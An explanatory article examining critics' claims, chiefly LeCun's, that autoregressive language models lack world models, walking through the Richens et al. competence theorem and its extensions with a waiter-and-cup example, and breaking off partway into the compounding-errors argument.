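# Do autoregressive language models lack world models? The critics' arguments and what a competence theorem says about them

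## What the critics deny and what they mean by a world model

An autoregressive language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on all the tokens before it. The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. Several prominent researchers argue that such systems, however fluent, have no genuine model of the world, meaning roughly that they cannot work out what an action would lead to. The best known of these critics is Yann LeCun, a New York University computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Other prominent researchers reply that no system can predict text well without learning a lot about what the text describes.

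In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues published a proof that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must encode a predictive model of its environment. Whether this result, the competence theorem for short, answers the critics depends on what they deny, and the two sides often use "world model" to mean different things.

### How an autoregressive language model works

Take a text of m tokens, x₁ to xₘ. By the chain rule of probability,

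P(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁).

This factorisation holds for every probability distribution over texts, so it does not by itself limit what a model can represent. Whatever the model represents has to show up in the factors, which are the probabilities it gives to each possible next token after a given beginning. A neural network with billions of adjustable numbers computes those probabilities.

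Suppose the text so far reads "She tilted the tray and the cup". The network might give "slid" a probability of 0.5, "fell" 0.3 and "rattled" 0.05, and spread the rest over the remaining vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, describes the same loop and points out that the predictor has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation in each pass. Once "slid" is in the text, every later prediction is conditioned on it, although the model can go on to write a correction.

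In pretraining, developers adjust the network on trillions of tokens of existing text so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. In reinforcement training, the model writes answers or uses software tools, a human or automatic scorer rates the results, and developers adjust the network to make high-scoring results more likely. An encoder turns patches of any input image into vectors that the network processes alongside the text.

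These additions weaken objections to learning from text alone, because the system also reads images and has had its parameters adjusted according to whether its attempts succeeded. They don't affect objections to producing text token by token, which apply to all current language models, whatever their training.

### A cup on a tray

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the meaning of the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and even action policies. The French data protection authority (CNIL) reports in *From language models to world models* that some people use it to mean "understanding the world" and others "predicting the future". For example, if a waiter is carrying a full cup near the edge of a tray, understanding the scene could mean representing where the cup is and how full it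 is, while predicting the future would mean working out whether it will fall.

A system might hold a representation of the present state, an internal encoding from which an observer could read where the cup stands, whether it is upright and how full it is. Researchers look for such encodings in a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The standard case is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, cites work in which researchers recovered the full board from this network's activations with over 99% accuracy. Such an encoding describes the present state but, like a photograph of the tray, does not show what will happen if the waiter stumbles.

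For that he needs a predictor that takes the current state s (full cup, near the edge) and an action a (tilt the tray) and returns the probability P(s'|s,a) of each possible next state s'. Engineers call this the transition function, and it is what "world model" usually means in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and reward. From here on, "world model" without a qualifier has this meaning.

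Such a predictor can help someone choose an action, which a plain forecast may not. Suppose the waiter tilts the tray on one walk in a hundred, and the cup falls 90% of the time when he tilts it and 1% of the time when he holds it level. Someone who watches thousands of walks without noting the tilts will learn that the cup falls on about 2% of them (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0189). That is a perfectly calibrated forecast of the next walk, but it is useless to a waiter who wonders whether he can safely tilt the tray, since the answer he needs is 90%. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists conditioning on actions among the three properties that separate a world model from a generic predictive model. A blog essay, *world models* (2026), draws the same distinction between prediction and "counterfactual prediction", and counts most video generators as doing only the first, because they continue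 a clip plausibly but have no input for what somebody does.

Recording the actions does not fully solve the problem either. If waiters tilt trays only when the cup sits in a holder, falls will rarely follow tilts in the records, and a system that learns those frequencies will predict that tilting is safe. A causal model has to predict the result of an intervention correctly, such as tilting a tray with a loose cup, even when the recorded frequencies are misleading.

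### LeCun's definition and his alternative

LeCun's definition includes this causal condition and adds another. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, LeCun (2026) defined a world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it and predicts the outcome. He added that the prediction omits most of the detail and takes place "in an abstract representation space". For the cup, such a model would keep the angle of the tray, the position of the cup and perhaps the friction between them, but not the reflections on the glaze. He also said that a world model should not be a world simulator, a digital twin, a generative model or a video generation system.

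He sometimes defines a world model less strictly. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that, in the same lecture, he explained it aloud as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. This is the ordinary transition predictor, with no mention of abstraction.

An earlier formula shows the parts. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitively Inspired Energy-Based World Models*, take it from a 2024 post by LeCun; with the encoder written out separately, as *world models* has it, it reads

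h(t) = Enc(x(t)),  s(t+1) = Pred(h(t), s(t), a(t), z(t)).

Here x(t) is the observation, say a camera image of the tray. The encoder Enc compresses it into a representation h(t). The predictor Pred combines h(t) with the previous estimate of the state, s(t), and the action, a(t). The latent variable z(t) represents whatever the observation does not show, such as whether the underside of the cup is wet. The formula gives a single next state for each value of z(t), so varying z(t) gives the range of outcomes the system should be ready for.

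LeCun's proposal for learning such a model is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns the observed present into a representation, another does the same for the observed future, and a predictor estimates the second representation from the first and the action. Training reduces the distance between the predicted and actual representations, so the system doesn't have to reproduce pixels or words. However, training can collapse, meaning that both encoders output the same vector for every input, which makes the prediction error zero even though they have learned nothing. JEPA training therefore needs a safeguard, such as adding a term that rewards informative representations or making one encoder a slowly updated copy of the other.

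V-JEPA 2 implements this architecture. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the model learned from more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. Its developers then trained an action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. Using this predictor, robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects they had no specific training for. The model learned its representation from video alone but needed the robot data to learn the effects of actions.

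Part of the dispute depends on how strictly one reads LeCun's definition. *Critiques of World Models* (2025) defines a world model as a generative model that draws the next state from p(s'|s,a), whereas LeCun explicitly excludes generative models and classifies language models as generative. If his definition specifies how to build a system, then language models lack world models by stipulation, and no experiment could show otherwise. If it instead describes what some part of a system computes, the question stays open, because the activations inside a language model are also an abstract representation space and might support predictions about actions even though the output is words.

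### Is a language model already a world model?

Some authors reply to LeCun that the opposition between language models and world models is false, because a language model is already a very simple world model. In a draft opinion paper, Dubois defines a world model as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a distribution over starting states. For a language model, the states are all finite token sequences, the actions are the tokens of the vocabulary, and the transition function appends the chosen token to the sequence. The language model itself supplies the policy, the rule that picks the next action. This satisfies the definition, so language models are a special case of world models, though a degenerate one.

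The mathematics is fine, and a critic can accept all of it. In the example, the state is the string "She tilted the tray and the cup", the action is "slid", and the next state is the longer string. The transition function is always right, but only about the string. A typewriter and a program that prints tokens at random have the same transition function, so having it cannot distinguish a system that understands cups from one that does not. Dubois concedes this, writing that the transition is trivial and that "all content is in the policy". This is close to LeCun's complaint that agents built on language models go straight from situation to action.

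Gladstone and colleagues make a similar claim with a different argument. They start from LeCun's formula, remove the action and the latent variable, and use the past observations as the state. This gives x(t+1) = F(x(1), …, x(t)), which is next-token prediction. They treat a token as an observation, while Dubois treats it as an action. The critic wants a prediction conditioned on an action, and neither choice provides one, because treating tokens as observations leaves no action to condition on and treating them as actions leaves nothing to predict.

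A language model can still be used as a transition predictor, with states and actions described in words. A prompt can describe a state and an action ("The full cup stood at the edge of the tray. He tilted it."), and the continuation can describe the outcome. Zhu observes that training text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so the same objective can teach what follows an action, which action explains a change, and what people tend to do in a given situation. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model's predictions are accurate, and whether it can handle interventions that its training text seldom describes.

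Dubois's second argument does not need the formal embedding. He holds that LeCun confuses the interface with the representation: the tokens are only the input and output, and the model of the world is in the activations. His main evidence is the Othello result. Others interpret the same line of research less favorably. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers who look for a coherent board find something more like "bags of heuristics", many disconnected rules of thumb that each work in some situations and may contradict one another. Even a readable board is a representation of the present state, and finding one does not by itself show that the network uses it to predict what a move would do.

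### Who holds which position

LeCun has not always completely denied that language models have world models. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he credited them with fluency and a "limited world model". At Brown two years later, he said that almost none of today's agentic systems, which take actions through software or machines, can predict the outcome of what they do. At a meeting in Seoul, he said that any system that acts in the digital world also has to predict the consequences of its actions (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). The weaker claim, that the world model is limited, is a matter of degree and much easier to defend than a total denial.

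LeCun has a commercial stake in the answer. He left Meta after twelve years and raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding for his own company (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The company, AMI Labs, builds world models on the JEPA design, and LeCun is its executive chairman. He used part of the Brown lecture to present the company and its plans. His stake is a reason to check his claims about what language models cannot do, and about how well JEPA performs, against other people's results. But it does not explain why he holds the view, because he had already presented an architecture with a world model as a separate module while still at Meta (LeCun, 2022).

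The other critics agree with his conclusion more than with his reasons. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. He thinks they lack a goal and experience that shows them whether their expectations came true. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, uses "world model" to mean something closer to a state representation, a stable, explicit record of entities and their properties that a system keeps up to date. He takes language models' illegal chess moves as a sign that they lack this record. Melanie Mitchell, who studies complexity and analogy at the Santa Fe Institute, asks whether the models' internal structure is compact and coherent or a collection of heuristics, and treats this as a question for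 careful experiments.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher at Stanford, emphasizes space and geometry. Her company, World Labs, builds models that generate three-dimensional environments. She agrees with LeCun that language is not enough, but she pursues a generative kind of model that his Brown list excludes.

On the other side, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that text is a projection of the world, and that a network which predicts it well enough has to learn about the people and events that produced it. He gives the example of a detective novel whose last sentence names the culprit, where predicting the name requires having followed the plot. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, also holds that predicting the next word very well requires understanding what came before. Both claims apply only to very good prediction, and neither man establishes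 how good it has to be, or whether a less demanding method, such as a large stock of heuristics, would predict nearly as well.

### Four arguments about different things

The case against language models rests on four arguments, and they do not all concern the possession of a world model.

According to the argument from compounding errors, each token has some chance of being wrong, so a long answer will almost certainly contain a mistake. This argument concerns how text is generated, so it would apply equally to a system that knew everything about cups and trays but occasionally slipped when writing it down.

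The planning argument is that a language model picks its next step without predicting and comparing the consequences of the alternatives. This is about whether the system uses a world model rather than whether it has one, since a system could contain an accurate transition predictor and never use it.

Proponents of the grounding argument hold that words connect to things only through perception or action, and that a model trained on text learns only from what people wrote down. LeCun adds that a small child has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model has through text. Correct answers about cups, for example, do not refute this argument, since its proponents can say that the system has only learned how people talk about cups.

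Finally, critics point to simple physical and spatial tasks that language models get wrong. Of the critics' arguments, this is the one new evidence could most easily weaken, because the next generation of models may pass the test. A language model that fails may also have no world model, a poor one, or a good one that its answers do not reflect. The competence theorem also starts from performance. It assumes success at goals, so it does not apply to a language model that fails at them, but one that succeeds must encode some transition function, regardless of where that function came from.

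## The theorem that competence requires a model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an agent must represent its surroundings if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. An observer who can give such an agent goals and see its first move can work out, within a known margin of error, how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. This holds whatever the agent's architecture and training. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed the opposite in 1991, that the world is its own best model and a machine can behave intelligently by responding to what it senses, without representing its surroundings.

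### The setting

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the agent sees the true state at every step. The probability of moving to each next state, P(s'|s,a), depends only on the current state and action and doesn't change over time. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A restaurant violates this last condition if a broken cup is gone for good, but satisfies it if the kitchen keeps sending out fresh full cups. These assumptions are routine in reinforcement learning theory, but together they exclude hidden information, changing rules and irreversible mistakes.

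A basic goal is a condition on the state or the action that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered series of basic goals, and its depth n is the number of basic goals in it. "Carry the cup to table four, then return to the kitchen, then pick up a second cup" has depth 3. A composite goal joins several sequential goals with "or", and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot may repair a faulty machine through a fixed series of steps, or it may find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on the odds of completing each option, so the robot should look for an engineer if the repair is difficult and try the repair if engineers are hard to find.

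The agent itself is a policy that takes the history so far and the goal and returns an action, with no randomness. Its failure rate δ measures it against the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less,

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it).

Failure rates are measured relative to the best possible agent, so an agent can have a low failure rate without succeeding often. An agent that reaches a goal 30% of the time when the best possible agent manages 35% has a failure rate of about 0.14 on that goal. An agent that reaches a goal 80% of the time when the best agent always reaches it has a higher failure rate, 0.2. The definition also doesn't require the agent to have consistent preferences or to reason in any particular way.

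### The bound

Theorem 1 concerns any agent that keeps its failure rate at or below δ on all goals up to some depth n greater than 1. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P = P(s'|s,a), with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.7 and a perfect agent (δ = 0) at depth 21, this gives √(0.42/20), or about 0.145. At depth 201 with δ = 0.2, it gives √(0.42/160), or about 0.05. The second agent is worse at each goal but competent at much longer ones, and its policy determines the transition probability more precisely.

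The error can be made small for any failure rate below 1 if the goals are deep enough. For P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent at depth 201. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one (δ = 0.9), the same bound holds at depth 2,001. Richens and colleagues also prove a finer estimate for small δ and large depth n, in which the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

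The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a cup falls from a level tray once in a thousand tries, the error bound at depth 201 and δ = 0.2 is about 0.0035, more than three times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the standard while treating the fall as impossible. Competence at goals of limited depth requires a model of common events, but not necessarily of rare accidents.

### How a choice reveals a probability

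Suppose that tilting the tray when a full cup stands near the edge makes the cup fall with probability 0.7. An observer who does not know this number gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- tilt the tray on the very first step, then complete ten tries in which the cup falls at most k times; or
- hold the tray level on the very first step, then complete ten tries in which the cup falls more than k times.

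In each try, the agent returns to the state "full cup near the edge", tilts the tray, and sees whether the cup falls. The first action only marks which alternative the agent has chosen. Each try adds two sub-goals (return and tilt, then obtain the outcome) and the marker adds one, so N tries make a goal of depth 2N + 1, which is 21 here.

After the agent's first move, skill hardly matters. There is no deadline, and every state can be reached from every other, so a competent agent returns to the starting position with probability 1 as often as it needs to. It cannot influence the falls, and the tilts are independent of each other. The number of falls X therefore follows the binomial distribution, with P(X = r) = (10 choose r) × 0.7^r × 0.3^(10−r). The agent can only pick the likelier alternative at the start.

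| k | Chance of at most k falls | Chance of more than k falls | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | hold level |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | hold level |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | tilt |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | tilt |

The observer gives the agent this goal for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes the k at which its first action switches. Here it switches at k = 7, so the observer estimates the probability at about 7/10. (The published algorithm subtracts half a step and returns 0.65, a difference that vanishes as N grows.) An optimal agent switches at 7 only if the true probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Ten tries therefore give the probability to within about a tenth, and a hundred would give it to within about a hundredth.

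An imperfect agent with δ = 0.2 may take the worse alternative only where its chance of success is at least 80% of the better one's. The ratio is 54% at k = 6 and 62% at k = 7, so this agent, too, has to switch at 7. An agent with δ = 0.5 may take either alternative at k = 6 and k = 7, but not at 5 or 8. It can therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate falls between 0.6 and 0.8. The bound in Theorem 1 covers the worst case of this leeway for every P, n and δ.

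The observer recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for each combination of state, action and next state. Although the theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, the proof uses only about n of these either-or goals for each transition. The observer learns about the transition from how the agent's first move varies from goal to goal, so a recording of the agent pursuing a single goal would not be enough.

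This makes the result stronger than Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the same purpose. According to that theorem, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator's policy is deterministic, and that a policy that takes the same action in every state would meet this condition. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 lets an observer attribute beliefs to anyone whose choices are consistent enough, but those beliefs may be false. The competence theorem recovers the true probabilities, because the agent's success depends on them.

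### Agents that look one step ahead

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, so it gives no guarantee. That might only be a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about myopic agents, which are competent only at goals settled by the next step, such as "the cup is on the floor at the next step". An optimal myopic agent needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve the goal.

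Suppose a myopic agent always tilts the tray when asked to drop the cup. This choice is optimal if the cup falls 90% of the time from a tilted tray and 1% of the time from a level one. It is also optimal if the figures are 2% and 1%, or if both are 50%, because then both choices are equally good. The proof uses the last kind of case, in which actions make no difference. Any choices a myopic agent makes are optimal in such an environment, and any given transition there can have any probability from 0 to 1. The policy therefore sets no limits on any transition probability. An observer who knows that the agent is optimal can still infer that the cup is at least as likely to fall from a tilted tray as from a level one, but this ranking is far less than a world model.

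Whether an agent is myopic depends on the goals at which it is competent, not on the size of its steps. Language models produce one token at a time, but the agents in Theorem 1 also produce one action at a time. If a language model reliably achieves goals twenty sub-goals deep, it is not myopic and Theorem 2 does not describe it.

### Recovering a model from agents that fail

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of random actions between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. They then gave each agent goals of various sizes, up to a depth setting of 600, and reconstructed the transition function from the agent's first moves.

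They used simpler goals than those in the proof. Each goal offers a run of one outcome or a run of its opposite, for example "the cup falls three times in a row, or it stays up once". If the probability P of a fall is 0.7, three falls in a row (0.343) are more likely than one non-fall (0.3), but four falls in a row (0.240) are less likely. An optimal agent's choices on these two goals show that P is between 0.68 and 0.72, and longer runs narrow the range further.

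For the agents with 500 steps of experience, the recovered probabilities were off by about 0.16 on average at the greatest depth. For those with 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 at the shallowest depth to 0.031 at the greatest, with nearly all of the improvement coming by a depth of 50. Ten thousand random steps amount to roughly 100 tries of each action in each state, and estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes over 100 tries would give an average error of about 0.03. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered almost everything the agents had learned.

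It did so even though the agents violated the theorem's main assumption. At every amount of experience and every depth, they failed some goals completely (δ = 1), in which case the bound guarantees nothing. But their average failure rate was low, and the average error shrank with depth at about the same rate as the theorem's worst-case bound.

The form of the goals may explain how an agent can fail so badly with a decent model, because small errors in the model compound over long runs. Suppose the chance of a fall is 0.7 and an agent puts it at 0.65. Given a choice between aiming for 30 falls in a row and ten non-falls in a row, it will choose the non-falls, and its chance of success will be about a quarter of the best agent's. With runs ten times as long, its failure rate is practically 1.

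The experiment provides less evidence about agents that have no built-in model. According to the paper's appendix, all of the agents tested were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its records and planned with them. The extraction procedure had no access to those estimates, so it passed a fair test. But the experiment did not test whether training without an explicit model produces an implicit one, and the support for that claim comes from the proof.

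### Dropping the strongest assumptions

Language models normally pick their tokens at random from a distribution, so assuming a deterministic agent is a real restriction. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption but requires δ to be below 1/2. Without this limit, the either-or goals would reveal nothing, because an agent could choose between tilting and holding level by flipping a fair coin. It would succeed half the time at every k, which is at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would contain no information about cups. When δ is below 1/2, the agent has to choose the likelier alternative more often whenever it is much likelier than the other, and the observer looks for the point where this preference reverses. The guarantee is looser than for a deterministic agent. For P = 0.7,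 100 tries and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.08 instead of 0.05.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals at which the agent must be competent. In the original proof, the two alternatives together list every order in which falls and non-falls can occur, or 1,024 sequences for ten tries. He shows that two sequences are enough for deterministic agents, using runs like those in the experiment, and that the error then shrinks as (log n)/n. These goals are simple to write down, but ten non-falls in a row have a probability of about six in a million, so nobody could confirm low regret on such goals by counting successes.

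A worst-case guarantee over all goals is difficult to establish, because no sample of goals can rule out a bad failure on another one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces it with average regret over the either-or goals, which an experimenter can estimate by sampling, and also allows random policies. The theorem then bounds only the average error over transitions. The bound includes a term proportional to the average regret, which greater depth does not reduce, whereas in the original theorem greater depth eventually makes up for any failure rate below 1.

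Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, go further and argue that no realistic agent is uniformly competent. They consider deterministic agents whose next action depends only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate δ below 1 there is some depth at which it exceeds δ on at least one goal. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which needs a bound only up to a fixed depth. But for such an agent, making the goals deeper while holding δ constant cannot drive the error to zero. A language model acts on all the preceding text, so the proposition as stated does not cover it, although language models are also known to be unevenly competent.

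Their solution is to certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends on that transition alone. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below 0.5, the error for this transition is at most

1/(2(n+1)(1−2δ)) + δP(1−P)/(1−2δ).

For n = 10 and δ = 0 this is about 0.045. For n = 100, δ = 0.2 and P = 0.7 it is about 0.078, and 0.07 of that remains however large n becomes. An agent might thus have a certified model of what happens when it tilts the tray, but not of what happens when it bumps into a guest. That partial model may be all it needs. Lu and colleagues point to web tasks in which success depends on a single step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. Their algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are compatible with it, so it can audit an agent in an environment the auditor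 already understands, but it cannot discover unknown dynamics.

### When the agent cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues leave open what happens when part of the state is hidden, and the later papers answer different versions of this question. Cifuentes keeps the original goals, which refer to true states, but lets the agent see only imperfect observations. An agent that moves at random will eventually return to the right state even if it observes nothing. The best achievable success rates are therefore the same as when the agent sees the full state, and the original proof still works.

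He calls the result somewhat counterintuitive. It holds even if all states look identical to the agent, so the agent may achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. The agent still has to know the underlying probabilities, because the goal specifies particular hidden states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know these probabilities.

Nayebi works with observations instead. The agent bets on whether a given series of actions will produce certain observations. An agent with low average regret must usually bet correctly when the probability is not close to one half. A bet at even odds shows only whether the agent puts the probability above or below one half, so these bets alone do not determine the probabilities. To recover them, an observer must ask the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known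 odds, and then vary the odds. This gives the observer a model of future observations, which may leave the hidden causes undetermined.

Competence also requires memory. Suppose two trays look the same, but the waiter saw someone fix the cup to one of them under a napkin. If he bets the same way about both, he will be wrong about at least one. Nayebi proves that an agent with low regret cannot have a memory that merges many histories of this kind, in which the present looks the same but the right confident bet differs.

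Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that must work out from experience which of several environments they are in. When two environments require incompatible actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent must remember something that tells them apart. They stress that an agent can remember which environment it is in without having that environment's transition function. An observer can decode the local transition probabilities from memory only if the memory also contains enough to predict the value of each action for an additional set of one-step test goals.

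### How much causal knowledge the model contains

The competence theorem yields the predictions about interventions that LeCun's definition requires, provided that choosing an action counts as intervening. Nayebi states this condition and proves that, under it, the recovered probabilities approximate the outcome probabilities when someone sets the action from outside.

He also proves that transition probabilities do not settle counterfactual questions about a particular occasion. Suppose a cup falls half the time whether the waiter tilts the tray or holds it level. In one restaurant, a hidden draught determines whether the cup falls, regardless of the tilt, so a cup that fell from a tilted tray would also have fallen from a level one. In another, the draught has opposite effects on tilted and level trays, so the same cup would have stayed up on a level tray. The transition probabilities are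 the same in both restaurants, so no agent needs to know which one it is in to achieve its goals.

Richens and colleagues note a related gap. If each state records both that the cup fell and that a guest jumped, the transition function does not show whether the fall startled the guest or the guest's jump knocked over the cup. An agent can pursue goals in a fixed environment without knowing which happened. In an earlier paper, Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that adapts to changes in the environment must know more of the causal structure. Critics who say language models break down in unfamiliar conditions are therefore asking for more than this theorem provides.

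### What follows from failure

According to the theorem, if an agent is competent, its policy encodes a model. Equivalently, an agent whose policy does not encode an accurate transition function exceeds the permitted failure rate on at least one goal of depth n or less. A critic who could establish on other grounds that language models have no world model could therefore predict that they will fail too often on at least one such goal. The critic could not say which goals or how many, and they might be goals that nobody would ever set.

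The theorem does not imply that an agent that fails lacks a model. An agent may have an accurate model and plan badly with it, misread the goal, or lose count of the sub-goals it has completed. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that planning errors could leave an agent far short of their standard even if it has learned a world model. Their algorithm might then miss knowledge that researchers could find by examining the agent's activations. In their experiment, agents failed some goals completely, but their policies still yielded a good model.

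Repeated failure can still be evidence against a system having a good model, but that inference is empirical and depends on ruling out other explanations. The theorem doesn't support it. The theorem does imply that a policy encodes a model if the policy achieves the right kind of success.

### What one must show about a language model

Richens and colleagues did not run their procedure on a language model. To apply the theorem to one, a researcher has to name five things and show that they meet the theorem's conditions.

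1. The environment. The theorem yields a model of one particular environment. If that environment is the text itself, as in Dubois's formal argument, the theorem does not apply, because a string that only grows never returns to an earlier state. A simulated restaurant that the model controls through typed commands would be suitable, but the conclusion would then cover that restaurant and not physics in general.

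2. The states. There must be finitely many, under fixed rules, and the model must see the current one in full unless one relies on an extension. There must also be a way back from each of them. Agents that use software often break this last condition, since they cannot unsend an email or restore a file they have permanently deleted. A simulator with a reset command satisfies it.

3. The actions. These could be tokens, typed commands or calls to a software tool, and the choice determines which transition function the theorem is about. One must also say where the agent ends. If a language model consults a physics simulator before each move, the policy of the combined system encodes a transition function, but the knowledge may sit in the simulator and not in the network.

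4. The goals. The agent must cope with ordered sub-goals and with alternatives whose odds vary. A benchmark that sets one fixed kind of aim does not test this, however many steps each task takes, because the agent never has to change its choice as the odds change. Language models do have a practical advantage here, since an experimenter can put "at most seven falls in ten tries" into a sentence.

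5. Low regret on those goals. A success rate is not enough, because δ depends on how well the best possible agent would do. In a simulator with known rules one can calculate this. For tasks in the open world nobody knows it, so an 80% success rate could mean near-perfect play or mediocre play. If the model samples its tokens at random, δ must also stay below 1/2, or one must use the version for average regret.

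If the regret condition fails, the observer can still ask the questions and compute an estimate from the answers, but nothing guarantees that the estimate matches the world. The observer would have to check it against known probabilities.

### What Richens and colleagues conclude from it

In their discussion of limitations, Richens and colleagues write that their proof shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. They also decline to make deeper claims about what the agent knows about its environment. This leaves open whether information encoded in this way counts as a genuine model. An accurate one-step model also doesn't guarantee accurate long forecasts, since errors can grow as a forecast lengthens.

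The paper concludes that its theorem favours building general agents with an explicit world model, and it cites LeCun's 2022 architecture as one example. For decades, one argument for training agents without an explicit model has been that models of complicated environments are hard to learn. If every broadly competent agent has to learn one anyway, leaving out the explicit model doesn't avoid that difficulty. The paper argues that designs with an explicit model can tackle the learning problem directly and may need less data, plan better and be easier to inspect and control.

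LeCun can therefore cite the theorem in support of his program, but it does not show that his approach is better. A developer who trains a language model until it is competent at deep goals will also have produced a world model, without designing one. Richens and colleagues suggest that pressure to succeed at many training tasks could create implicit models, which would explain why large models sometimes handle tasks they never trained on. The proof does not address which method needs less data and computation to learn an accurate model. With either method, the theorem implies that training a broadly competent agent is at least as hard as learning how its environment works. If nobody can learn how an environment works, no agent is guaranteed to succeed at long tasks in it.

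## The argument from compounding errors

The competence theorem applies only to agents that succeed at long series of sub-goals. LeCun's best-known argument against language models implies that they cannot do this, because every token they write carries some risk of a mistake and the risks accumulate.

### The formula and its history

All possible texts form a tree that branches at every token, and only some of its branches lead to correct answers. Let e be the probability that a newly written token takes the model off those branches. If e is the same at every token and the model can never get back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

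P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

For e = 1%, this probability halves about every 70 tokens, or roughly every 50 words. To be correct 80% of the time over 10,000 tokens, a model needs an e of about 0.0022%, or one fatal token in 45,000.

| Risk per token (e) | Correct over 100 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens | Over 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
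| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.002% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

LeCun presented the argument in March 2023, at a New York University debate on whether language models need sensory grounding. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In posts about the debate, reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that training can make e smaller but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He added that a solution would have to give up token-by-token generation while keeping the fluency.

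In his slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, LeCun gives the formula without any conditions and calls the problem unfixable "without a major redesign". In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman the same year, he acknowledged that treating the errors as independent is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. By his seminar at New York University on 10 September 2025, the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to the trade publication PPC Land, but the conclusion had not changed.

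The formula sets no particular limit on length. Any process with a fixed chance of fatal error fails eventually, and how soon depends on e. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the length H at which a system with accuracy p per step still succeeds with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At s = 50%, raising p from 99% to 99.9% lengthens H from 69 steps to 693, a tenfold increase from a gain of less than one percentage point. That gain would look like stagnation on a test of single steps. LeCun is right that training cannot reduce e to zero, but a user who needs 10,000 tokens only needs e to be small enough for an output of that length.

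How small it is depends on what counts as an error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and points out that it assumes e is constant, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from them.

### Does the risk stay constant?

The first two premises are easier to assess with a more general formula. Let e₁ be the chance that the first token is fatal, e₂ the chance that the second is fatal if the first was not, and so on. Then

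P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ).

This holds whether or not the errors are independent, because each factor is already conditioned on the earlier tokens. The probability decays exponentially if the risks stay above some fixed positive level. If they shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the token's position, the probability falls only as a power of the length. If they shrink in proportion to 1/t², it levels off above zero.

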